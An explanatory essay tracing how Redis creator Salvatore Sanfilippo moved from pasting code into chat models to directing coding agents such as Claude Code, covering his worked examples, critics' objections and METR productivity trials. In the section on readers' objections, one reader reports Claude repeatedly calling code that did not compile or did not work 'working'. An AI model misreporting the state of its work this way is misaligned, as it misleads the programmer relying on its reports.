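# Salvatore Sanfilippo's move from chat-based coding to coding agents

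## How did Sanfilippo code with chat models, and why did he advise against agents in 2025?

Salvatore Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, is the Italian programmer who created Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory so that programs can read and write it quickly. Since January 2024 he has written publicly and in detail about how he codes with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For almost two years he copied code by hand between his terminal and a chat window, and in July 2025 he advised other programmers to do the same and avoid coding agents. By January 2026 he was describing work he had done with an agent, Claude Code, and by July 2026 he thought that reading the generated code was mostly pointless.

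Sanfilippo's record of coding with models is useful because he is hard to please about code and will notice when a model writes more than the job needs. He built Redis in 2009, stepped away in 2020 and returned in December 2024 as an "evangelist", a go-between for the company and its users (Trollope and Sanfilippo, 2024, *Welcome back to Redis, antirez*). On his blog, antirez, he described himself at the time as "an extremist only about software design". He noted with pleasure that after four years away he could still build Redis by typing one word, "make". He was also writing a new data type for Redis, and he wrote its central algorithm from scratch so that he could tune every part himself. Two months later, in a blog post called *We are destroying software*, he blamed complex build systems and "an absurd chain of dependencies" for making programs bloated and fragile.

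In chat-based coding, the programmer gives a model code and instructions in a chat window and moves its answers into the project by hand. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until the task is done. In both cases, the answer depends on the context, which is the text the model is given, such as code, documents and instructions. The programmer chooses the context in a chat window, while an agent's software selects most of it automatically.

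"Vibe coding" is different from using coding agents, though people often confuse the two. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025, according to Communications of the ACM, for a kind of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". In *There is no Vibe Engineering*, the engineer Tselovalnikov (2025) wrote that the key difference from normal coding is that the engineer converses with an agent and inspects only the final outcome. Sanfilippo uses the term to mean asking for software in general terms and accepting what the model makes without taking part in how it is made. But a programmer can use an agent and still read every line it changes, so a good argument against vibe coding may not apply to using agents.

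### January 2024: good at Python, poor at C

Sanfilippo published his first long account, *LLMs and programming in the first days of 2024*, on antirez when OpenAI's GPT-4 was his main model. GPT-4 did best when he understood the problem and lacked only the details. For example, he had learned machine learning with the Python library Keras and wanted to switch to another Python library, PyTorch, without working through its documentation. He would show GPT-4 his neural network, describe his data, and ask for code to reshape the data to fit the network. Then he checked the dimensions at the Python prompt.

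Sanfilippo's Bluetooth client had to talk to some small wireless devices. He found nearly all the cross-platform libraries unusable, so he had to use macOS's own interface in Objective-C, a language he had last used ten years before. ChatGPT wrote little of the final program. Mostly, he pasted in his own broken attempts and it explained what was wrong. He was certain he could have written the program alone, but equally certain that he would never have tried, because it was too minor to be worth the effort. A comparison of hours worked with and without the model would not include this gain.

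He let the model write everything only when the program was more or less disposable. GPT-4 took thirty seconds to write a script that plotted a neural network's training curves. It also wrote a script that calculated average nightly prices from his Airbnb bookings and ran correctly the first time. He stressed that in all these cases he could quickly tell whether the answer was nonsense.

In C, by contrast, he used models as "a more convenient form of documentation" and little else. He showed why with a worked example involving a Bloom filter, which is a compact way of recording which items a program has seen. It has a row of *m* bits, initially zero, and *k* hash functions, each of which turns an item into a position in the row. Adding an item sets its *k* bits to one. To look an item up, the program checks the same bits. If any of them is zero, the item was never added; if all are one, it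 probably was, though other items may have set those bits. With *n* items stored, the chance of such a false positive is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Sanfilippo asked GPT-4 for a filter that would hold 100,000 strings with at most a 5% chance of a false positive, and told it to concentrate on the hashing. The code sized the table at about 623,500 bits, which is right for that target. It also included a formula for the number of hash functions, which gives four, but it used only two, with a comment about adding more "if needed". Two ideal hash functions give a false positive rate of (1 − e^(−0.321))², or about 7.5%, which is one and a half times the target. Four would give 5.03%. Sanfilippo did not do this arithmetic; it is added here.

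His own complaint was about design. A decent filter needs one function that can yield any number of unrelated hashes of the same string, and GPT-4 had written two similar functions, much as a poor tutorial might. When he asked for the better function by itself, he got one he found "significantly more acceptable", so the model could do the piece but had not seen that the larger task called for it. (Even that function has a flaw he did not mention. For strings of equal length, switching from one hash to the next shifts every result by the same amount, so two strings that collide under one hash will often collide under the others.)

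GPT-4 also failed with GGUF, the file format that the program llama.cpp uses to load compressed models. Sanfilippo gave it the data structure and the decoding function, but got back a useless explanation and sample code with the wrong indexes. He worked the format out with pen and paper, and bet that models would be able to do it for him within months.

### Early 2025: compilers, and a bug in Redis

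By the end of 2024 he was calling Claude his "reasoning / editor / coding partner" on antirez, but he still did not want it working alone. In early 2025 he wrote in a Hacker News discussion, *Vibe Coding and the Future of Software Engineering*, that people who cannot code should go ahead and vibe code, since they would otherwise have nothing. He thought people who can code had better options that let them understand every line and keep bad code out. He compared the situation to the days when assembly, the processor's low-level language, was "a hell lot better written by hand" than generated by a compiler.

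Compilers got better and most programmers stopped writing assembly, and Sanfilippo accepted that vibe coding might likewise be the right way one day. The comparison is slightly generous to vibe coding, though, because a compiler translates a program that someone has already specified exactly, whereas a request in English leaves most of the decisions open, and even a better model will have to settle them somehow. Another objection in the same discussion was blunter. Sanfilippo had offered his YouTube videos as examples of careful AI use, and one reader who watched the first replied that Sanfilippo already knew where the bug was, and that the models had failed to find it after twenty minutes of prompting.

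Better evidence came on 29 May 2025, when he published *Human coders are still better than LLMs* on antirez. He had been writing vector sets, a new data type that stores items as lists of numbers and finds the ones most similar to a given item. It keeps them in a graph called an HNSW, where each item links to its near neighbors on several levels. In Sanfilippo's version every link must be reciprocal, so if A links to B, B also links to A. Redis saves the graph to disk with its links in place, because rebuilding it item by item would take about a hundred times longer. A corrupted file could therefore load with a link from A to B and none back. If a user then deleted B, Redis would follow B's links to find the neighbors to update, miss A, and leave A pointing at memory that no longer held B. This bug, called a use-after-free, can crash a program or give an attacker a way in.

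The obvious fix was to check each link by searching the other item's list for the link back. This worked, but it increased the time to load 20 million vectors from 45 seconds to about 90. Sanfilippo asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model, for something faster. Its best suggestion, even after he asked again, was to sort each list and use binary search. He already knew that technique and doubted it would help with lists of only 16 or 32 entries.

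His own idea uses XOR, a bit operation that gives zero when a value is combined with itself. Redis represents each link as the addresses of its two items, always in the same order, plus the level, so the link from A to B looks identical to the link from B to A. As it loads the graph, Redis XORs every link into a single running total, without any searching. Reciprocal links cancel out, so if the final total isn't zero, some link has no partner.

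He then asked Gemini to look for collisions, and its reply identified a real one: memory addresses resemble each other, so three stray links might happen to cancel. Sanfilippo added that an attacker could often guess the addresses. So he put a random seed S in front of each link, ran the result through a fast 128-bit hash function H, and XORed the hashes:

R = ⊕ H(S, A, B, level), taken over every link in the graph, with A and B in sorted order.

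If every link has its partner, R is zero. If any link lacks one, an ideal hash would give zero in only about one in 2^128 cases. He ended the post unsure whether he would use the scheme, but he did use it. A code comment he printed in a later post on antirez, *Scaling HNSWs*, describes this check and calls it "basically free".

Sanfilippo concluded that people are still better at "strange and imprecise solutions". One conversation with one model about one bug is weak evidence for that, but it does show how he was working. He came up with the ideas and the model tested them, though he allowed that he might only have thought of the trick because he had a "smart duck" to talk to (programmers sometimes debug by explaining the problem to a rubber duck). The conversation also shows a limit of the chat window, since he never found out whether binary search would have been fast enough, and an agent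 could have written it and timed it.

### The July 2025 case against agents

Sanfilippo gave this advice on 20 July 2025 in *Coding with LLMs in the summer of 2025 (an update)*, on his blog, antirez. He objected to leaving models to work unsupervised, but he recommended them for trying out ideas, discussing designs, writing parts of a program to a clear specification, and working in unfamiliar territory, such as assembly for an old Amiga computer. Gemini and Claude had also caught many of his bugs in vector sets before they reached users.

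Sanfilippo's first objection to agents was the quality of their code. When left alone with a nontrivial goal, he argued, models wrote "fragile code bases that are larger than needed", full of choices that looked fine locally but were poor overall. Above a certain level of complexity, they failed. He made an exception for tests and small utilities of a few hundred lines.

Sanfilippo also argued that a model does good work when given a lot of context: the relevant papers, as much of the code base as fits without degrading its answers, and a "brain dump" from the programmer. The brain dump should cover the goals, the rules the code must never break, promising ideas even if half-formed, and bad solutions that look good, with the reasons they are bad. Vector sets were too new to appear in any model's training data, so he pasted in their README file, and the model could then use them expertly.

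He objected to the coding tools for this reason. Many of them used retrieval, in which software searches the project and passes the model only the fragments that seem relevant. He thought this "destroys LLMs performance" because the model gets only part of the code and the programmer does not know what is missing. He wanted to use the strongest model and choose exactly what it received. In the Hacker News thread about the post, he added that programmers who reach a model through other software sometimes do not get quite the same model.

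Finally, he told programmers to copy code manually between the terminal and the model's web page, because "this guarantees that you follow every process". He used the vim editor, the model's official website, and the command pbcopy, which puts text on the clipboard. He wrote that programmers who work this way keep a strong understanding of all the code and its design, and learn as they go.

Better models and tools can remove some of these reasons. Bloated code and outright failure on hard tasks were problems with the models of mid-2025, and they stop being reasons once the models improve. The complaint about retrieval is mostly about the tools of the time, and better tools can fix it. The claim about copying by hand concerns the programmer's understanding of the code. A better agent does nothing to improve that understanding and may well reduce it, since the programmer has less reason to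 look at the code. However, the value of understanding the code can change.

Sanfilippo did not draw this distinction. He advised programmers to test agents from time to time and go back to the terminal whenever the agent did worse than they could. Once agents did "superb work", he wrote, "I'll be the first to switch", and he would go on coding by hand just for passion. His condition for switching concerned only quality, not whether he could still follow every step, which suggests that he valued control mainly as a way of getting good code. He thought the change was inevitable, though he gave no date, and expected that people would then decide the "what & how" while AI did many coding tasks alone.

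### Programmers who had already switched

Plenty of people agreed with him. In *Coding with LLMs in the summer of 2025 (an update)*, a blog entry about the post, Willison (2025) said he also preferred to paste exactly what the model needs into the web page. But many commenters in the Hacker News thread thought the argument was already out of date. Several pointed out that Claude Code, unlike the tools he described, can read whole files into the context. One user, lmeyerov, kept two or three agents running at once and checked on them every five to fifteen minutes. He reasoned that a task might take four times as long this way, but that this was worthwhile if it took half as much of his own time.

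Sanfilippo had also tried Claude Code. He wrote in the thread that the tool had built him a Telegram bot to alert him when Commodore 64 computers came up for sale. The bot worked after a few iterations. When he then looked at the code, he "wanted to puke", but he did not care because the program was a throwaway.

The best-known counterexample is Armin Ronacher. In his talk *Agentic Coding* that June, Ronacher (2025) introduced himself as the creator of Flask, a popular Python framework for building websites, and said he had spent a decade at the software company Sentry. On 4 June, more than six weeks before Sanfilippo's advice, Ronacher (2025) reported in *AI Changes Everything* that he now mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off", on a new project. He did not think he programmed any faster, but he felt he had gained 30% more time in his day, which he spent reading a book or at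 the playground with his child while the agent worked.

These two respected programmers had much the same models available but reached opposite conclusions within weeks of each other. Differences between their tools explain some of this. Sanfilippo's complaint about hidden context applies much more to an editor that retrieves fragments than to Claude Code. But he had also used Claude Code and disliked the code it wrote.

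The kind of software probably explains more. Another user in the thread, airstrike, thought that the field and the programming language mattered ten times more than anyone's setup, and a third suggested that Redis might gain little from agents. Sanfilippo was working in C on a database that one stale pointer can crash, while Ronacher was starting something new. But lmeyerov's team used agents almost daily on compilers and GPU code, which he considered close to Sanfilippo's work.

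Ronacher reviewed the agent's changes from the start, which suggests that he didn't simply have lower standards. Looking back that December in *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) said that he still treated the work as regular software engineering and reviewed a lot, and he called the unreviewed AI code that strangers sent to open-source projects an insult. The two men seem to have wanted different things from the models. Sanfilippo wanted "the sharpest code possible" and was willing to give it his own attention, while Ronacher wanted to free up some of his. Neither measured anything, and Ronacher admitted that he had "nothing to back up my opinions" where he disagreed with the conventional wisdom. But his routine weakens the case for copying code by hand, because a programmer who reads an agent's changes before accepting them can also know what is in the code.

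## What made him switch to coding agents at the turn of 2026?

Sanfilippo changed his way of working within about three weeks. In a post on antirez on 20 December 2025 about the year in AI, he divided programmers into those who treat LLMs as colleagues and those who use them as independent agents. He was still in the first group, writing that "all my interaction is via the web interface of Gemini, Claude". On 11 January 2026 he described a week of work with Claude Code in another antirez post, and concluded that in most projects the only good reason left to write code by hand was "to have fun". Willison (2026) linked to the post the same day in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* and was glad that someone had been "brave enough to say this".

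Sanfilippo had already used an agent, Claude Code, to build the Telegram bot whose code he so disliked in July 2025. In January 2026 he let an agent change software he cared about, including Redis. He had long expected AI to automate programming, and had left his job in 2020 to write a novel about the automation of work, but he had thought automated programming was still at least a few years away.

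### Four tasks

In the January post, he listed four tasks he had finished in hours instead of weeks by prompting the model and occasionally looking at the code to guide it.

Linenoise is his small C library for editing a line of text in a terminal. He wanted it to support UTF-8, the standard encoding for most of the world's writing. A UTF-8 character can take up to four bytes, so a line editor that counts bytes will sooner or later misplace the cursor. He had also always wanted a framework for testing line editing with an emulated terminal that reports what each character cell displays, but he could not justify so much work for a side project. He described what he wanted and the model wrote it. As with his Bluetooth client in 2024, he gained a program he would probably never have written himself.

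Some Redis tests were failing occasionally because of timing problems and deadlocked network connections. Claude Code reproduced the failures, found the causes and fixed the bugs.

He also asked Claude Code for a C library to run embedding models similar to BERT, an early language model from Google. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Claude Code wrote the 700-line library in five minutes. It gave the same output as PyTorch and ran 15% slower. The agent also wrote a Python tool to convert the weights of an existing model, GTE-small.

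The last task involved Redis Streams, a data type that works like a log. Sanfilippo had spent the previous weeks changing its internals and had a design document for the work. When he gave the document to Claude Code, it reproduced his changes in 20 minutes or less, and he said it took that long mostly because he was slow to check and approve its commands.

None of the four tasks was a controlled comparison. Sanfilippo chose the examples, three were in projects he had created, and the weeks he saved are his own estimate. The Streams task comes closest because he had already done the work himself. But Claude Code started from a finished design, so the 20 minutes don't include the time he had spent deciding what to build, and he did not report how closely the two versions matched.

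### Why an agent could do what a chat could not

The occasional test failures best show what an agent adds. Suppose a test fails once in a hundred runs on average. Someone has to run it 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure once, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. After a fix, it takes another 299 clean runs to be about as sure that the bug is gone. If the failure is a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other, much of the evidence exists only inside the stuck processes and disappears when they exit.

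A model in a chat window can read the source code and guess at the cause of the failure. Sanfilippo would then have to run the test hundreds of times, inspect the stuck processes, paste in what he found, and start again after each wrong guess. Claude Code itself kept running the tests until the failure appeared, inspected the state of the processes, and changed the code.

The tool also affected which model he thought was best. In a Hacker News comment posted as antirez, he said that Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, was "bad on the web" for him compared with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but very good in Claude Code. He explained that Opus needs to iterate to reach a solution, while the others are sometimes better at the first attempt.

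In a hypothetical example, a model that solves 60% of problems at the first attempt looks better in a chat than one that solves 40%. But if tests reveal each failure and the weaker model gets four attempts, it will solve 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, assuming the attempts are independent (real ones are less so). A programmer who compared models by pasting code into their web pages, as Sanfilippo had recommended in July, could therefore easily have underrated Opus 4.5.

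An agent can correct its mistakes only if it can detect them, and Sanfilippo took care to make that possible. Before he had Claude modify a Commodore 64 emulator, he told it to add a connection that let it read the registers and memory, check the custom chips and set breakpoints while the emulator was running. After that, he wrote, "the work is of a different kind". His emulated terminal for linenoise could also help an agent detect mistakes, and PyTorch provided a known output for the embedding library to match.

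### The models of November 2025

The models had also improved. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, less than a week after Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. *November Inflection* (2026), by the software writer Martin Fowler, treats that month as a turning point and quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. Fowler also places GPT-5.2 in November, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. He probably took the error from a Willison post of 4 January 2026, which he quotes.

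Willison (2026) said in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" in November. He credited a year of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code, and the model learns from the results. In his December post, Sanfilippo had predicted that improvements to reinforcement learning would be the next big thing in AI. He gave the example of making a program faster, where a model can keep improving for a long time because speed is easy to measure.

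Opus 4.5 was only a modest step by general measures. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists it at 152 on the research group's combined benchmark index, compared with 148 for the model Anthropic released in September and 153 for the one Google released on 18 November. This fits Willison's view that a small improvement had carried the models past a threshold, after which they could solve many harder coding problems.

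But the release of a better model does not fully explain the timing. Opus 4.5 had been out for almost four weeks when Sanfilippo wrote that he used only web interfaces. Fowler and Willison both point to the Christmas break, when programmers had time to try the new agents. The dates fit, though Sanfilippo did not give this as his reason. His remark about Opus on the web suggests that he could not have seen the improvement until he opened Claude Code.

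He had also changed his model and his tool at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from his experience alone which mattered more. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, a writer who had already used coding agents extensively for six to nine months also reported a "meaningful jump" with Opus 4.5. So the agents had probably improved, and Sanfilippo was probably not just discovering what Ronacher had known since June. But Willison admitted that he and others got carried away over the holidays. His own projects included a JavaScript interpreter written in Python, which he called "buggy, slow, insecure", and he has since quietly retired quite a few of the others.

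### His other reasons

In his comments on Hacker News, Sanfilippo gave more personal reasons. If he had a clear design for a feature and could build it in two hours, he thought it would be too egocentric to spend two weeks on it just because he loves writing code. He found the transition painful, but he also enjoys design and could concentrate on that. He would still write code himself where a model could not compete, and he would keep writing very small programs as a form of human expression, which he compared to poetry. This is close to what he had promised in July.

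He also wanted to warn other programmers. He thought that many were unprepared to lose what had defined their profession, the ability to write code, and that accepting the change early would make it easier. He had a YouTube channel about AI, so he was not a neutral observer, but he disliked part of his own conclusion. He wrote in the post that he did not want AI to succeed economically, that he was worried about people losing their jobs, and that the technology was too important to be in the hands of a few companies.

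### What readers objected to

Many readers on Hacker News were not persuaded. One had tried for at least a year to get similar results by writing specifications, which describe what the software must do and how it should work. For anything beyond routine code, this reader usually spent more time dealing with the model than writing the code by hand would have taken, and wanted to know how Sanfilippo spent those two hours. Another had asked Claude for help with Apple's media interfaces in a Rust program. Claude alternated between code that did not compile and code that compiled but did not work, which it repeatedly described as working.

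Sanfilippo had a plausible explanation for at least some of these differences. He suggested that a reader who was rewriting 70% of the model's output send back a list of things to fix, and added that the existing code matters a great deal, with more convoluted code leading to worse results. His own code bases are simple and mostly in C, which he thought was "a big factor" in his success. He now found models consistently better at C than at any other language, including Python, the reverse of what he had found two years before.

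If he is right about this, it weakens his claim about "most projects". Most professional programmers work on code that is larger and messier than linenoise, much of it written by people who have since left. He said in the post that isolated programs suit LLMs best and that systems programming is especially suitable, so he knew his was a favorable case.

Another reader pointed out that Sanfilippo already knew each of the four problems well, and that learning them had probably taken him far longer than any time AI could save. This is a fair description of the Streams task, and he accepted part of the point when he wrote that success depends on the programmer's ability to form a clear picture of the problem and communicate it. But he does not have to relearn Redis for every new feature, so AI can save him time repeatedly. A newcomer to the same code may save much less.

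A harder objection is that it is unclear how anyone will acquire such knowledge in future. One reader compared programmers to electricians, who take years to learn to bend conduit and balance circuits, and to piano students, who could practice their arpeggios or buy a keyboard that plays them at the press of a button. Beginners may need the practice, even if skilled pianists can make good use of the button. Sanfilippo's results give this worry some support, because he directed the agent with judgment he had built over decades of writing code by hand, so his results cannot show what happens to people who start with agents.

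Others asked for evidence. Sanfilippo replied that if a week with Claude Code or Codex did not convince them, there was nothing he could do. This was a weak answer because, as one reader explained, programmers tend to overestimate how much LLMs speed them up.

### How his estimates compare with METR's trials

The best-known evidence for that objection comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools dated from February to June 2025, so this result is now mostly of historical interest.

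METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. With AI, tasks took these 10 developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people declined to take part. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR is more confident about the direction in its progress report for February 2026, where it writes that recent models seem to cause "material acceleration".

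Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, so doing it in two hours would be a 40-fold speedup, far larger than any in METR's data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the results and estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most. But the tasks missing from the data are the kind that Sanfilippo described. One participant avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

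The trials therefore cannot refute his estimate for a well-specified feature in a code base he knows, but they make it unlikely that a typical programmer's whole week speeds up nearly that much. His later experience suggests the same. The Redis Array type he began that January took four months, about as long as he would have needed before LLMs, though he wrote on his blog, antirez, that he got a lot more done in that time.

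### flux2.c

A week after the January post, Sanfilippo started a larger project. On 15 January the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2-klein-4B, a model that generates images from text, and over the following weekend he set out to run it with a program in plain C that needed no other software. In the program's README, *FLUX.2-klein-4B Pure C Implementation*, he called it his first open-source project in which he "wrote zero lines of code". Claude Code wrote it, on a subscription that cost him about 80 euros a month.

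According to a comment quoted in Willison's *FLUX.2-klein-4B Pure C Implementation* (2026), the project became possible only when Sanfilippo told Opus to keep a file of implementation notes and add whatever it discovered as it worked. In July he had wanted to choose all of the model's context himself, but now the agent was writing some of it.

An early version was correct but slow. On an Apple M3 Max, it took 22 seconds to make a 256 by 256 pixel image, while PyTorch took 11. In a later version of antirez's README, that time was down to 5.6 seconds, and the program roughly matched PyTorch on 1024 by 1024 pixel images, at 26 seconds against 25. Another app, Draw Things, made the larger image in 14 seconds. The project also had a way to give the C program the same inputs as a Python version and compare the results, so an error could be traced to one stage of the process.

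Sanfilippo wrote none of the code, but he gave Claude Code corrections and design hints as it worked. He described this steering as "vital" to the program's design, implementation choices and correctness.

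## How does his "automatic programming" differ from vibe coding?

In a post on antirez on 31 January 2026, Sanfilippo called work like flux2.c "automatic programming", a term he already used on his YouTube channel. He also asked people to stop saying that Claude had vibe coded a program for them.

He defined vibe coding as generating software with AI "without being part of the process at all". The vibe coder makes a very general request, gets the first idea, design and code the model produces, and at most reports what doesn't work. In automatic programming, a person aims for high quality and uses AI to make software that strictly follows their vision. That vision can cover anything from the overall design to how the AI should write a certain function, and deciding what to build is a fundamental part of the work.

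These definitions depend on who makes the decisions, not who types the code. Sanfilippo argued that the same model gives "vastly different results" depending on who guides it. Karpathy's original idea was slightly different, in that the programmer forgets that the code exists. Someone who writes a detailed specification and never looks at the code is vibe coding in Karpathy's sense but not in Sanfilippo's. This difference mattered later because by July 2026 Sanfilippo himself thought that reading the generated code was mostly pointless.

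He did not mean "vibe coding" as an insult. He had already told people who cannot program to go ahead with it, and now he wrote that it "democratizes software production". In July 2026 he repeated on antirez that it was welcome for people without technical skills who want a say in how their tools are made. But he thought the term misdescribed what an expert does with an agent.

In the January post, Sanfilippo also wrote, "The code I generate in this way is mine." His example was Redis, which at the start contained little technical novelty, only basic data structures and networking code that any competent systems programmer could have written. He thought it became useful because of its ideas. This is a fair argument that ideas can matter more than clever code, but he also wrote the code for Redis himself, so the example doesn't show how much credit someone deserves for the ideas alone.

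Some readers questioned the name on Hacker News, where dvrp (2026) posted a link to the essay, *Automatic Programming*. One recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s the term referred to compilers. Another objected that if you have to steer something, it isn't automatic. Sanfilippo expected the name to be temporary. He replied that people would soon just say they had programmed something, much as nobody mentions having used an editor.

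### A Z80 emulator with no prompts

In February 2026 he gave a worked example on his blog, antirez. Anthropic had recently asked its Opus 4.6 model to write a C compiler with no internet access and almost no steering. Sanfilippo agreed with keeping the agent offline, but he didn't see why Anthropic hadn't given it the processor's documentation or a summary of compiler research. So he set up his own experiment, which would take an hour or two. He asked for an emulator of the Z80, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s. An emulator is a program that imitates a chip so that its old software can run on a modern machine.

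He began with a specification in plain English. The emulator should execute a whole instruction at a time rather than a single clock cycle, so that it could run on very small computers. It should still count the cycles, and it should handle the unofficial instructions, which work on the real chip though its maker never documented them.

The same file contained rules for the agent, which had to keep the code simple and well commented, write a detailed test suite, rerun the tests after every major change, and test each solid piece of progress before committing it to the repository. It could not go online or stop to ask questions. It also had to keep a log of its work. The agent's software condenses a long context to make room, a step called "compaction", and the agent had to reread the rules file each time this happened because its instructions might be lost.

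Next, he started a Claude Code session just to collect documentation. The agent searched the internet and wrote the useful facts about the Z80 into text files, and Sanfilippo added some test programs. He then deleted the session because the agent might have come across other people's emulators during the search. He gave the specification and the collected files to a new session, which wrote the emulator. He watched to make sure it stayed offline but gave it no further instructions.

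Claude Code finished in 20 to 30 minutes, with no prompts along the way. It wrote about 1,200 lines of C, or 1,800 with comments and blank lines. The emulator passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two test programs that run Z80 instructions on many inputs and compare the results with those from a real chip. ZEXDOC covers the documented behavior, and ZEXALL adds the undocumented effects. The agent implemented the instructions one class at a time and fixed the bugs that its tests revealed. It needed no help partly because the tests were so exact, which is rare in programming tasks.

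Claude had very probably seen other Z80 emulators in training, and starting a fresh session does not remove what it learned from them. Sanfilippo answered that the agent had not reproduced a finished program from memory, since it worked step by step and made mistakes. He also removed the project's history, told new sessions of Claude Code and Codex that someone had probably stolen the code, and had them compare it with the major Z80 emulators. They found only well-known patterns and things every Z80 emulator has to do the same way.

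This makes wholesale copying unlikely. It does not show how much the agent drew on the documentation and how much on its training, which matters because the documentation was the point of the experiment. Sanfilippo suggested repeating the task without documentation and comparing the results, but had not found the time.

### The cassette loader

He then used the same procedure for the ZX Spectrum, a 1982 British home computer with a Z80 processor. His specification was much more detailed this time because he wanted an emulator for devices with little memory. For example, the emulator had to use the Spectrum's 16 KB of built-in software without copying it. The agent took 10 minutes, and the emulator ran the game Jetpac with sound straight away.

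It had more trouble with cassettes. The Spectrum loaded programs from audio tape by timing the changes in a signal, which it read as a single bit called EAR. A standard tape encodes a zero as two pulses of 855 clock cycles each and a one as two pulses of 1,710. A screen frame lasts 69,888 cycles, so the emulator has to flip the bit about 41 to 82 times per frame, each time at nearly the right cycle.

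The agent got the timing wrong. Its code ran the machine a whole frame at a time and used callbacks, functions that the emulator calls while it runs, to supply the tape signal. Sanfilippo asked it to move the work of a single step into a separate function, so that the main program could update the tape, run one step and repeat. The tapes loaded a few minutes later.

He thought the agent had struggled because it could not easily run the graphical version and watch the screen border change as data came in. With better feedback it might have found the answer by itself, so the episode does not prove that the job needed a person. But it does show what he meant by taking part. Sanfilippo could tell that the program was divided in the wrong place and say where to divide it, while a vibe coder could have reported only that tapes didn't load.

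### Redis Array

The Redis Array type was a much larger job, and he was far more involved in it. An array stores each value at a numbered position, and he wanted Redis to have one that was fast even if most positions were empty. He described the work on antirez in May 2026.

He spent all of January, the first month, on the specification. For days he wrote it by hand, setting out the reasons for the new type, its C structures and the exact behavior of its commands. Then he argued with Opus, and later with GPT-5.3 in Codex, about which design compromises were right and what was too elaborate. He said the specification "evolved a lot" as a result. The models therefore contributed to the ideas as well as the code, which slightly weakens the distinction he had drawn in January, when he wrote that programming was now automatic but vision was not "(yet)".

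In the second month, Codex began the implementation while Sanfilippo constantly reviewed its code, and he realized his own design was wrong. The array consisted of slices of 4,096 positions and a directory that pointed to them. He wanted users to be able to store a single value at a position like 293,842,948,324 without wasting memory. That position is in slice number 71,739,001, so a directory that is a plain list with eight bytes per slice would need about 574 MB to reach that one value. He therefore added another level, a "super directory" that points to smaller directories, which the array starts to use only under certain conditions. He wrote that he "took no compromises" because he had AI to do the extra work.

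Then he read all the code, line by line. Everything worked and the tests were extensive, but he still found many small inefficiencies and design errors, and he rewrote many of the modules, partly by hand and partly with AI. In the third month he stress tested the result in many ways. While trying out uses for it, he began storing text files in arrays, including one meant as a shared store of instructions for his agents, and decided he needed a command to search them, which became ARGREP. He built it on TRE, an existing library for matching text patterns. He found that TRE was very slow at searching for several alternatives at once, so he made it faster with GPT's help.

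Sanfilippo estimated that AI had not shortened the four months of work but had let him reach "a level of complexity that I would have otherwise skipped". He used AI for tiring jobs, such as support for 32-bit systems, and for help looking for bugs in the complicated algorithms. He concluded that high-quality systems programming still requires the programmer to be fully involved.

Redis accepted the change soon afterwards. The code was still only in a branch on 4 May, when Willison (2026) built *Redis Array Playground*, a web page for trying out the commands. By the end of the month it was in the finished version 8.8 (Redis, 2026). *Announcing Redis 8.8* (Kogan, 2026) presented it as the main new feature and gave the company's own benchmarks. In those tests, an array of 100,000 elements handled 675,000 random reads a second, compared with 133,000 for a list and 626,000 for a hash, the Redis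 type that stores values under names.

The best-argued criticism of the Array had little to do with AI. In *Redis and the Cost of Ambition*, Charles Leifer (2026) described the patch as an example of how AI tools can help "a talented and tasteful systems engineer", but he questioned why Redis needed it. Redis already had several types that could act somewhat like arrays, and he thought it had lost its identity over the years by trying to be a document database, a search engine, an event platform and more. He preferred Valkey, a rival version of Redis that has concentrated on speed and reliability. He added that he respects Sanfilippo and was not criticizing him.

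The benchmarks partly support both men. Arrays are five times as fast as lists for random reads, but only 8% faster than hashes, which Redis has had for years. Sanfilippo also had his own use for ARGREP, whereas he designed Disque, a message queue, in 2015 without needing one himself. Leifer says he predicted that Disque would be abandoned.

Leifer's complaint matters here because Sanfilippo counts choosing what to build as part of automatic programming. A programmer has a strong reason to leave out a feature that would take months of tedious work. AI removed some of that work for Sanfilippo, and he responded by building more. He may well have chosen correctly, but a programmer with less restraint could use the same method to produce the kind of bloat Sanfilippo has complained about for years.

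### A difference of degree

His January definition does not fit his own examples perfectly. He had listed "continuous steering" among the things that a person contributes, yet he gave the Z80 agent none. He still called that project automatic programming, with some reason, because he had made decisions about speed, memory and unofficial instructions before the agent started. The definition therefore has to include direction given in advance, but then it is hard to say how much is enough. He described the Z80 specification as "high level ideas", and someone who asked for "a Z80 emulator in C that passes ZEXALL" would also have given some direction.

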